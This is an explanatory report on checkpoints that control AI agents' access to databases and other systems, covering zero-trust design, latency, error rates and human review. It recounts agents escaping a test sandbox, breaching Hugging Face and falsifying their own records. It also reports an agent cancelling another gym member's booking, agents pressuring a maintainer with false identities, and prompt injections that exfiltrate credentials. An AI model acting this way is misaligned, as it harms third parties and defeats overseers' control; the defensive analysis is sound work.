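The idea behind checkpoints dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force's defences kept outsiders out but did little about a malicious user with a legitimate account. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in each cell. Because a row can stand for a program, the design should also work for agents.

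A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to test completely.

Anderson criticised a Honeywell operating system that suspended its memory checks while it did work for a user. The system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test fully. A database looked easier to protect. Anderson thought a secure query system was possible even on 1972 computers if its builders were trustworthy, it checked every reference to the database, and its users could only send queries.

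By 1975, computer scientists were calling the second requirement complete mediation. To meet it, a system needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Its designers also have to be careful about reusing earlier decisions, because permissions may have changed since. A related principle is to refuse anything the rules don't explicitly allow. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a user will soon complain, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed.

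NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, US government guidance from 2020, divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant access. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and creating any credential the session needs. An enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and lets through only what is approved. One policy engine can therefore serve many enforcement points.

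A checkpoint at the edge of a company's network leaves everything behind it open to anyone who gets through. NIST's guidance compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security check can walk around the whole boarding area. NIST therefore recommends putting checkpoints as close as possible to the systems they protect.

### Correcting one customer's address

Suppose a customer of the retailer has moved house, and an agent starts a run to correct the address in the database. The retailer has a rule for this task that lets a run read one customer's record and change the address. The customer's number is 4817, and the run is number 312. A request could pass through the checkpoint as follows:

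1. The run presents a token that names the run, the agent and the customer-service employee for whom it is acting.
2. The policy engine compares the request with the rule for this task.
3. If the rule allows the request, the checkpoint obtains a just-in-time credential for the database and adds it to the connection. The agent never sees the credential.
4. The database carries out the request.
5. The checkpoint records the request, the decision and the result.
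6. When the session ends, the checkpoint withdraws the credential.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from Cloudflare, a network and security company, that adds a precaution to the second step. The checkpoint makes a fixed copy of the whole request, including details such as the customer number, and then executes that copy. Otherwise, a program could get approval for one customer and then change another customer's data. The token alone cannot prevent this because, even when a private key protects it, the usual proof covers the request's web address but not its contents.

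HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* demonstrates the third and sixth steps with the company's own product, Boundary. An agent investigates a broken web server, looks up the affected customers in a database, and repairs the server after a person types "yes". The agent uses a different temporary account for each job, and each account's name includes the employee's username, the agent and the time. Boundary removes the account that came before the repair account when that earlier account's session ends.

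Now suppose that the run sends three commands, perhaps because the model makes mistakes:

| Command | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE customers SET address = '…' WHERE id = 4817` | Changes one customer's address | Allowed |
| `UPDATE customers SET address = '…'` | Gives every customer the same address | Refused |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | Deletes the whole table | Refused |

Each log entry includes the run number (312), the employee, and the team that owns the agent. If someone later asks who tried to delete the table, the retailer can give an answer that Delinea's customer could not.

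The second command is the hardest to refuse. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), a study of database queries written by language models, defines a role's policy as a set of permitted combinations of table, column and operation:

Π ⊆ tables × columns × operations

For the address correction, the set might be {(customers, id, SELECT), (customers, address, UPDATE)}, where SELECT means reading. The policy would block the deletion of the table, which is not in the set. But it would allow the second command, which only updates the address column, and the retailer would lose every address it has. The rule also has to limit the run to the row where the id is 4817. That number must come from the original task, because the agent could supply the wrong one.

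A checkpoint can also hold a request until a person approves it. *AgentWall* (2026) tests a control for agents on personal computers. The control blocks requests to delete a table, but asks the user before allowing an agent to delete the rows in it. In *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure*, Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services, recommends human approval for high-risk actions and automatic decisions for routine ones. Silverlock would limit approvals to actions that the task's rule already covers, so that a hurried employee can't give a run new permissions with one click.

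### Where to put the checkpoint

Companies have at least five places to put a checkpoint, and these differ in how much of the request the checkpoint can read.

| Placement | What it checks | What happens to the command to delete the table |
|---|---|---|
| Session broker | Who may connect to which system | Depends on the permissions of the temporary account |
| Database proxy | Each command on its way to the database | Refused before it reaches the database |
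| API or MCP gateway | Each tool call and its details | Never arises if the only tool is "correct an address" |
| The database's own rules | Each operation, and sometimes each row | Refused, unless the account has the right to delete the table |
| Network layer | Where a connection goes, and how | Usually passes, if the run may connect to the database |

A session broker checks access once, when a connection opens. HashiCorp prefers this approach because gateways that inspect every request can become more complex as the number of agents grows, but Boundary then relies on the temporary account's permissions to prevent harmful commands. If the account in the address example could change any customer's record, the run could too. Boundary can replay recordings of SSH sessions, in which users type commands on a remote machine, but HashiCorp says replay for other protocols is still to come. The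 retailer would probably need the database's own log to see exactly what the run changed.

A proxy can check each command only if it can parse the database's language. According to SiliconANGLE, Delinea's product sits within the protocol and checks individual commands. Delinea says the product covers databases, SSH hosts, Kubernetes clusters, cloud consoles and MCP servers. However, a program with a direct route to the database can bypass a proxy. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives this as the main reason for putting enforcement inside the database.

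Databases already have permission systems, and some can restrict access to individual rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a row rule works like an extra condition on every query. If the rule limits run 312 to customer 4817, the update without a customer number changes only that customer's address. The database doesn't report an error, so the run may never detect that it sent the wrong command. Row rules also don't control who can delete the table, which depends on who owns it.

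These built-in permissions are awkward when access depends on circumstances. Yelisetty and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who may read only cardiology records, and only during a shift and from the hospital's network. Their system, ARCADE, adds a small extension to MySQL or PostgreSQL that sends these access decisions to a separate policy engine. The database enforces the engine's decision, so a client that connects directly to the database still has to pass the check.

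ARCADE calls the policy engine only when the database's own permissions would refuse a request. If the analyst's login already has full access to the customer table, the policy engine will never check the analyst's script. A company would first have to replace such standing access with narrower rules. The prototype also checks access only to databases, tables and columns, not individual rows, so enforcing the rule about customer 4817 would still need a row-level check.

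An API or MCP gateway can avoid much of this difficulty by offering agents a few narrow tools. If a tool accepts only a customer number and a new address, an agent cannot use it to delete a table. The gateway still has to check that the number is 4817, and it cannot stop an agent that connects to the database without using the tool.

The network layer is the least precise place for a checkpoint, because a checkpoint there can usually read a connection's destination but not its encrypted contents. It can still block a run from contacting the database, or from sending data to an unknown website afterwards. For companies with old databases that cannot work with their own gateways, NIST suggests putting one gateway in front of a group of systems, but warns that it may not protect each system individually.

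Some controls instead sit beside the agent and check its actions before they leave the agent's program. AgentWall and FORGE both work this way. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested FORGE on several kinds of agents. These controls can use more information, such as which documents the agent has read. But a company has to install them on each agent, so it must find the agents first. Delinea's argument that finding them can wait therefore applies only to a checkpoint at the asset.

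### Permissions that shrink during a run

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model combines controls beside the agent with controls on the network. It treats each run as a separate agent with its own permissions, which come from a template for the task. The run can access only what the template, the person behind the request and the agent's own service all allow.

The most unusual part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions as the run reads sensitive data. It is meant to prevent leaks that take several steps, each acceptable alone. Silverlock illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. The run has ten minutes and may fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact a vendor's support desk, and post a summary to the finance team.

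When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the agent until it has removed the run's access to the processor and the support desk and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the system blocks the attempt, even though the template originally allowed contact with the support desk. If the agent tries a direct connection instead, the network blocks that too.

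The agent can still post its summary, a status and some totals in a fixed format with no free text. Silverlock acknowledges that data could leak through a badly designed format, a compromised recipient or a route outside the controls. The ratchet also blocks legitimate work if its rules are too broad, and any component that fails to confirm a change will delay the run.

Silverlock also says that nobody can yet be confident of building such a system for an agent that serves several people. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them in an answer to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice.

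*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's model, which also decides access for each action rather than each application, for both people and agents. It combines fixed rules with automated judgments about risk. According to InfoQ (2026), a suspicious action can trigger an automatic investigation or a demand for more verification. Silverlock considers the two models compatible, because Cloudflare's reduces what an agent can do and Google's checks the actions that remain.

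Both designs still lack independent evidence. Cloudflare's is a reference architecture, which describes how the parts should fit together, and Silverlock reports no measurements of it. Google says early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse, but this is Google's own assessment.

### Why the length of a run doesn't matter

At a checkpoint, an agent's request triggers the check, so a five-second script and an eight-hour session have the same chance of being checked. That chance is 100% if every request must pass through the checkpoint, a property called complete mediation. An hourly scan, by contrast, has only a 5% chance of catching a three-minute run.

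A checkpoint also doesn't depend on an alert arriving before the run ends. The request has to wait for the decision, so the table remains intact even if the run ends a second later.

The checkpoint also doesn't have to recognise the agent. If a rule forbids anyone to delete the customer table through the analyst's account, the checkpoint can block the command whether it came from the analyst, their home-made script or an intruder. It needs to distinguish between them only if different rules apply to them. Gilliland says companies can give an agent different permissions from the person whose login it uses, but they first need a way to tell the two apart.

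The log has the same limitation if the script uses the analyst's login. The checkpoint can therefore protect the table from unknown agents more easily than it can list them.

Long runs may be harder to control if the checkpoint decides on access only once per session. A run that opens a connection at 9 a.m. could still be using it at 5 p.m., after the employee has lost the right to see the data. NIST recommends repeating the check during a session, for example after a set time or when the user requests a new resource.

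### How much delay checks add

The decision itself is usually very fast. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway on a separate machine from the agent, and *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compared a cloud service with a check on the agent's own machine. The next table shows their results and those for the systems already described.

| Source | What the researchers timed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | A decision at the gateway, including two database writes | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
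| Yelisetty and colleagues | Extra time per MySQL query | About 0.06 ms |
| *AgentWall* | A decision on the user's computer | About 0.2 ms on average |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A decision with 32 agents working at once, measured from the agent's program | Median 0.72 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call*, cloud service | A decision, not counting the network trip from the agent | Median 53 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local | A decision that required starting a separate Python process | Median 174 ms |

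In a one-minute run that makes 20 requests, ARCADE would add about a thousandth of a second in total. The cloud service would add about 1.1 seconds, or 1.8%, and the slow local check about 3.5 seconds, or 5.8%. Even the longest of these delays would probably bother few users.

Some published figures are lower still but cover less of the process. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports decisions that take between half a microsecond and four microseconds, but cautions that this measures only the decision engine, not the full path of a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also measured decisions in microseconds, and identifies classifying each record as the main remaining source of delay. A checkpoint that must first work out whether a document is confidential could therefore be much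 slower than one that only looks up a customer number.

Yelisetty and colleagues provide the most useful measurements for a database, because they also tested their system, ARCADE, under demanding conditions. On a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale business, ARCADE reduced transactions per minute by 3.9% on MySQL and 1.3% on PostgreSQL. In a more demanding test with 16 simultaneous connections, MySQL handled 15.6% fewer queries per second. These tests ran the policy engine on the same machine as the database. When the researchers added a 50-millisecond network delay, a query that had taken 5 milliseconds took 56.

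Overload is a more serious problem. At 1,000 requests per second, the policy engine answered 99% within 15 milliseconds. At 1,200, the median wait exceeded one second, and above 1,400, about a tenth of the requests failed. ARCADE treats a failure as a refusal, which keeps the data safe but stops legitimate work. A company could reduce the risk by running several policy engines.

In the demanding test, MySQL still handled over 22,000 queries per second, far more than the policy engine could have evaluated. The database presumably reused most of its earlier decisions, which ARCADE stores for a limited time. Under the principle of complete mediation, such reuse calls for skepticism. To reduce the risk, ARCADE has every database discard its stored decisions when an administrator changes a policy, and cancels the change if any database fails to confirm. A company can relax this rule to keep working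 during a network failure, but some databases may then briefly apply the old policy.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three other shortcuts with similar problems: skipping the check for low-risk requests, reusing decisions without considering what has changed, and checking requests in batches. Attackers can exploit each one, and the survey describes fast enforcement without such gaps as still an open research problem.

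### How often checkpoints decide wrongly

A checkpoint can err by allowing something harmful or refusing something legitimate. Small tests mostly show that the rules work as intended. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* blocked all four dangerous actions that a model attempted, including reading secrets and deleting an audit log. AgentWall made the expected decision in eight of nine listed cases. In the ninth, it refused to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user.

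Yelisetty and colleagues tested how ARCADE handles failures by cutting the network, crashing the policy engine and sending it malformed messages, among other things. None of these failures caused ARCADE to grant access. This is good evidence that the system fails safely, but it doesn't show how often the policies are wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE beside an agent and measured both kinds of mistake on larger sets of tasks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with a simple defence that repeats the user's request, and in 0.9% when FORGE was added. But FORGE also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%, or to 33.2% under a stricter policy. The agent used GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer agents may behave differently with and without FORGE.

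The results for customer service were much better. FORGE enforced an airline's rules on matters such as cancellations and baggage, and a shop's rules on refunds and payments. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, probably because FORGE gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action, so the agent can correct its mistake. The same kind of control can therefore help or hinder an agent, depending on how well the rules fit the work.

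Refusals can also add more time than the decisions themselves. In another test, a group of agents researched drug side effects and needed approval before reading a government database. In 15 trials without FORGE, they read it 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they never did, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, mainly because blocked agents had to request approval and try again. FORGE blocked 40 requests in its 15 trials, so each refusal added about three seconds if refusals account for all the extra time.

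All of these are laboratory results. In their posts, Delinea and HashiCorp explain what their products are supposed to do, but not how often the products delay or wrongly refuse real work. If a product has a mode that only records what it would have refused, a company considering it could run that mode first and compare the results with what its employees needed.

### Writing the rules

The amount of work depends on how many different tasks a company uses agents for, not on how many runs it starts. In Cloudflare's model, someone writes one template for each task, and every run of that task uses it. If the company with 5,000 runs a day uses agents for 40 tasks, it needs 40 templates.

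Rules that can refer to circumstances also reduce the work of managing access. Suppose a hospital has ten departments, three shifts and two locations. With ordinary database roles, it might need 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 roles to give each doctor the right access. Yelisetty and colleagues can express the same restrictions in a single rule that compares the doctor's department, the time and the network address with the permitted values. They found that a decision took about 1.6 milliseconds with either ten rules or 10,000.

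Many companies will start with rules written for people. The airline and retail rules in the customer-service test were hundreds of lines of ordinary English. FORGE can use a language model to translate such rules into a formal language, but the translation may omit a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a matching formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the original text.

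Automatic checks can find a rule that contradicts another or refers to a table that doesn't exist, but they can't detect that an administrator wrote "all customers" and meant "one customer". Yelisetty and colleagues recommend human review, gradual introduction and good logs to catch such mistakes. There seem to be no published figures on how many hours companies spend writing and maintaining these rules, though this work may well be the largest cost of a checkpoint.

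Silverlock proposes using the log to improve the templates. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing a task to fail, the system suggests adding the permission. A person decides, and the change applies only to future runs. Human review matters because a permission unused for months may be essential in an emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

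## Where do checkpoints fail?

The checkpoint in the address example could block the command to delete the customer table because the command had to pass through it. But the retailer probably also has a nightly backup, a copy of the database for testing and an export for the marketing team. An agent that can open any of these can read the same customers' details without passing through the checkpoint.

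### Routes around the checkpoint

A checkpoint can fail because it leaves a single operation unchecked. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man who had asked his AI assistant, an OpenClaw agent, to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) recounts that the agent tested the idea by removing the person in first place. According to Men's Fitness, the booking system checked whether someone could create a reservation or join a waiting list, but apparently not whether they could cancel another member's place. Information Age reports that the man asked the agent to undo the change, but it said the system's permission checks prevented it from doing so, so the checks that did work may have blocked the repair.

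A list of agents would not have helped the gym, which cannot know what software its members use at home. Checking that the reservation belonged to the account cancelling it would have stopped the request, whether it came from an agent or a member. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the case by advising online services to use appropriate authentication and individuals to have a person review what their agents do. Authentication alone would probably not have stopped the request, since the agent was presumably using a real member's account.

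The usual remedy is to make the asset refuse every connection that doesn't come through the checkpoint, and every operation that has no rule. The retailer would also have to put the backup, the test copy and the marketing export behind checkpoints, or delete them. Old reports and applications that connect directly to the database will then fail until somebody writes a rule for each, and the company may be tempted to make exceptions for the ones it can't fix.

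### Agents that use a person's login

The script the analyst wrote has all the permissions of the login it uses, and the checkpoint can't distinguish it from the analyst. Shared logins cause the same problem among agents. After its own agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reported that many of its research runs had shared one credential for an internal service. A shared credential shows that a request came from one of the runs, but not which one.

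In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) recommends recording the person, the agent and the running program separately in every authorisation log. To do this, a company has to move agents off employees' accounts, which takes work.

A simpler option is to apply the same limits to the analyst and the script. If the analyst's login can read only 100 customer records an hour, the script can't quickly copy the whole table. But then the analyst can't prepare a report on 5,000 customers without asking for an exception.

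### Permitted actions that do harm

A checkpoint can apply its rules correctly and still allow damage if an agent has more authority than the person directing it. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The requests come from a trusted agent with the right permissions, so they look legitimate in the logs.

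An employee can exploit an agent in the same way without breaking into anything. In another of the agency's examples, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

One remedy is to check the authority of whoever made the original request, as well as the agent's. Bhushan's design, like Artis's, does this with permissions that can only narrow as one program calls another, and a record of who delegated the task. The update agent could then refuse to delete the logs for an employee who isn't allowed to delete them. But every system in the chain has to check the permissions and the record and pass them on, which may mean replacing or adapting older systems.

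Even this doesn't help when the person has the necessary authority but the agent does something the person didn't want. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

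One proposed solution is a monitor that records which data went into each file. It compares each proposed action with the user's instructions and blocks the action if it finds a violation or that record is incomplete. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, it reduced the rate of harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

Like other controls that sit beside the agent, the monitor works only for agents the company has already found. It can also block harmless files, because it treats a new file as if it may contain sensitive data from any of its sources, even if the agent copied none.

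### Small reads that add up

Suppose the retailer limits each run to 100 customer records. An intruder who controls an agent starts 200 runs, each of which reads 50 different records. No run uses more than half its allowance, but together they take:

200 × 50 = 10,000 records

A per-run limit is especially weak against short-lived agents because the count restarts with every run. Lowering the limit to 10 records would only force the intruder to start 1,000 runs instead of 200.

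A limit per owner or per asset applies to the total across runs, so it doesn't reset when a run ends. The next table uses invented limits to show what would happen if all 200 runs belonged to one owner and nobody else read the data table that day.

| Limit | Records taken that day | How an intruder could still take 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per run | 10,000 | No change needed |
| 1,000 per owner per day | 1,000, from the first 20 runs | Use ten owners' agents, or take ten days |
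| 3,000 per day for the whole table | 3,000, from the first 60 runs | Take four days |

Both of the stronger limits have drawbacks. A limit per owner requires a reliable link between each run and its owner, so the company must again do part of the work of keeping an agent list. A limit for the whole table doesn't need that link, but it can block legitimate work. If customer-service staff normally read 2,500 records a day, only 500 remain for everyone else. An agent that used up the allowance in the morning would also lock those staff out for the rest of the day.

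The count must also cover every route to the data. If the retailer runs four database proxies and each keeps its own count, a limit of 1,000 becomes 4,000 in practice.

Attackers already spread their work across many short runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July break-in as many thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events.

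### Systems that nobody marked as valuable

The break-in at Hugging Face began with systems that a company could easily leave off a list of its most important assets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability in isolated environments, with some safeguards reduced. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. They used this service to leave messages for one another, then found ways to reach the internet through it.

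The agents also found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. They used these and some previously unknown vulnerabilities to get into a system that processes uploaded datasets, where they obtained credentials for more important systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack.

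A list of agents would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI had started the runs itself, and Hugging Face could not have listed another company's agents. OpenAI even had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same series of tests, but the on-call staff misjudged the danger. They decided that they didn't need to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

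Checkpoints had mixed results. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, so the agent went through the package service instead. At Hugging Face, some attempts to read further secrets failed because the credentials didn't permit it, but other agents gained administrator-level access. Stricter limits on the package service and the dataset system would probably have reduced the damage, but they might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents exploited vulnerabilities in the systems that were supposed to contain them.

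Combining the two approaches looks more promising. OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, but had not used it in these tests. When OpenAI later applied it to records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. A company can use such a reviewer only on agents it has found, so a list would help.

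The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. It is still safer for a checkpoint to keep its own log where agents can't change it.

To avoid overlooking systems like the package service, a company can rate each system by what it can reach as well as by the data it holds. A server with no confidential data still needs protection if it stores other systems' credentials or connects an isolated network to the internet. The drawback is a much longer list of important assets. Delinea's advice to start with a few critical systems is attractive partly because the list would be short.

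### Harm where no checkpoint stands

An agent can also harm people outside the company without touching any of the company's important assets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered this during a cybersecurity test in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge, in which agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

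In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It warns that the test conditions were unusual and that it's still unclear to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI had started all 122 runs, so a list of agents would not have prevented the incident. Checkpoints in front of AISI's own databases would not have helped either, because the agents didn't attack AISI's systems or try to escape the test environment. Bhushan calls this an "authority failure", in which an agent misuses access it already has, as opposed to the "containment failure" at OpenAI, where agents broke through the controls.

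A checkpoint on outgoing traffic might have helped. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. General security monitoring did not detect the activity until 28 July, three days after it began.

Outgoing traffic is hard to control without stopping useful work. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. If a company allows connections to GitHub for the same reason, an agent can also use them to submit malicious code. The checkpoint would need to read the contents of encrypted requests to tell downloads from submissions. The company might instead allow downloads only from an internal store, but OpenAI's package service shows that such a store needs protection too.

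A checkpoint in front of a database also doesn't protect files on an employee's laptop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Many agent programs ask the user to approve actions on these files, but the study found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases.

### How carefully people review requests

Human review worked in AISI's test, where the maintainer was judging a proposed change to a project they knew. An employee who supervises an agent may instead face hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

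Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how well people handle permission requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced a normal request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

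Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding a person to every decision would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6%), and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

The test may underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product with the automatic check. Its announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test.

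Data from ordinary use also suggest that people approve many requests out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. People may pay more attention when they have a meaningful choice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

The file-damage study found similar behaviour. In 80 of the 105 cases involving user review, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

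Better requests can help, though they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
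| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's likely effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Real reviewers might do worse than these volunteers, because harmful requests are much rarer at work and the volunteers had only 12 decisions to make.

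Even with the best design, the company with 5,000 runs a day would need almost six full-time employees to review requests. This assumes that each run needs one approval at the median time of 33.2 seconds, which adds up to about 46 hours of reviewing a day. If all the requests were legitimate and reviewers made mistakes at the same rate as the volunteers, they would also refuse about 700 requests a day.

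*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that companies should treat human attention as a limited resource, because sending more actions for review can make the outcome worse. This supports Auth0's advice to reserve human approval for high-risk actions.

When a company asks for approval less often, it relies more on rules and automatic reviewers, which also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. The analysis found that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and an automatic review they couldn't inspect, and that a permission set in advance might not suit a later situation. Learning the rules from past approvals is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue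 rather than a real preference.

### Is a list of assets easier to keep?

A company that relies on checkpoints still needs a list of its assets and the routes to them. The assets themselves are much easier to list than short-lived agents. A database usually lasts for years, appears on somebody's bill and has a team that notices when it stops working. It also runs continuously, so even an hourly scan can find it.

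The routes to these systems are harder to list. If the retailer has 20 important systems, and people and programs can reach each one through an application, an administrator's console, a backup, a test copy and a reporting tool, the list has 100 entries. Each application may also offer dozens of operations, and the gym's system failed because of one operation. Agents can also add to the list. An agent that saves the customer table to a file during a three-minute run creates a new copy to protect.

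Missing a route on this list also matters more than missing an agent in the inventory. Any agent that finds the unlisted route can avoid the check, including agents the company has approved, whereas the checkpoint can still refuse harmful requests from an unlisted agent.

Mistakes in a list of routes are easier to discover than mistakes in a list of agents. If the database accepts connections only through the checkpoint, a legitimate program that uses a forgotten route will stop working, and somebody will report it. A forgotten agent causes no such failure unless a checkpoint refuses unregistered agents. Restricting connections to the database doesn't reveal forgotten copies of the data, so the company has to search for those separately.

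The list also needs regular testing. OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear by accident, sometimes because several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. It recommends that companies have AI agents continually try to break through their controls. This could reveal a new route before an attacker finds it. But the company would be running agents that are good at breaking into systems, and would have to contain them better than OpenAI did in July.

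## What does a company lose if it guards its assets but keeps no list of agents?

Suppose the retailer puts a checkpoint in front of its customer database and stops looking for agents. The checkpoint can refuse a harmful request from any agent, known or unknown. But the retailer won't know who is responsible for each agent, what agents do in systems without a checkpoint, or which agents nobody uses any more.

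### The case for listing first

Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the penetration testing company Cobalt, would start with the list. He told Columbus that a company's first step is "to know what you have". The next is to work out what each agent's permissions let it do, and tools to enforce rules come later. Cobalt is independent of the vendors in Columbus's article, so Obadiaru probably has less to gain from this advice than most of its supporters.

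Obadiaru is a former auditor, and auditors must be able to trace and explain every access decision. An auditor can predict fairly well what a person could do with access to a company system. An agent chooses its own steps, so the auditor needs to know at least that it exists, what it connects to and whose permissions it inherited.

A company can enforce some rules on agents it doesn't know exist. For example, a database can block the deletion of a table whoever sends the command. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore goes too far when it says that companies cannot enforce policies on assets they don't know exist, but its argument does hold for rules that treat one agent differently from another. To let the supplier agent read stock levels and nothing else, the retailer has to recognise that agent and know what it is for.

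Many companies seem to overestimate how well their permissions fit their agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for the vendor Cequence Security. Of those surveyed, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the access they needed.

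### What each use of a list requires

Supporters of listing agents mention several uses for an inventory, and these uses require different records. Few require a live list of the runs in progress, which is the hardest kind of record to keep for short-lived agents.

| Use | Record it depends on | Is a checkpoint's log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents that used a compromised component | Logs of what each run loaded, and configuration files | No, it usually records requests, not components |
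| Stopping those agents while they run | A live list of runs | No, but the checkpoint can refuse their next requests |
| Removing abandoned agents | A list of agent definitions with the date of each one's last run | Only for permissions on protected systems |
| Finding who is responsible | A list of agent definitions with their owners | Only if requests identify the agent and the person |
| Reconstructing events | Logs, and a record of past permissions | Yes for protected systems, no elsewhere |
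| Meeting legal duties | A list of the AI systems the law covers, and their logs | Usually not |

### Finding agents that share a compromised component

CrowdStrike demonstrated the first use at its conference in September. An engineer's Claude Code agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion containing a hidden instruction to load a "skill" (a package of instructions for a particular kind of task) and send out its AWS credentials. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the attempt, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill.

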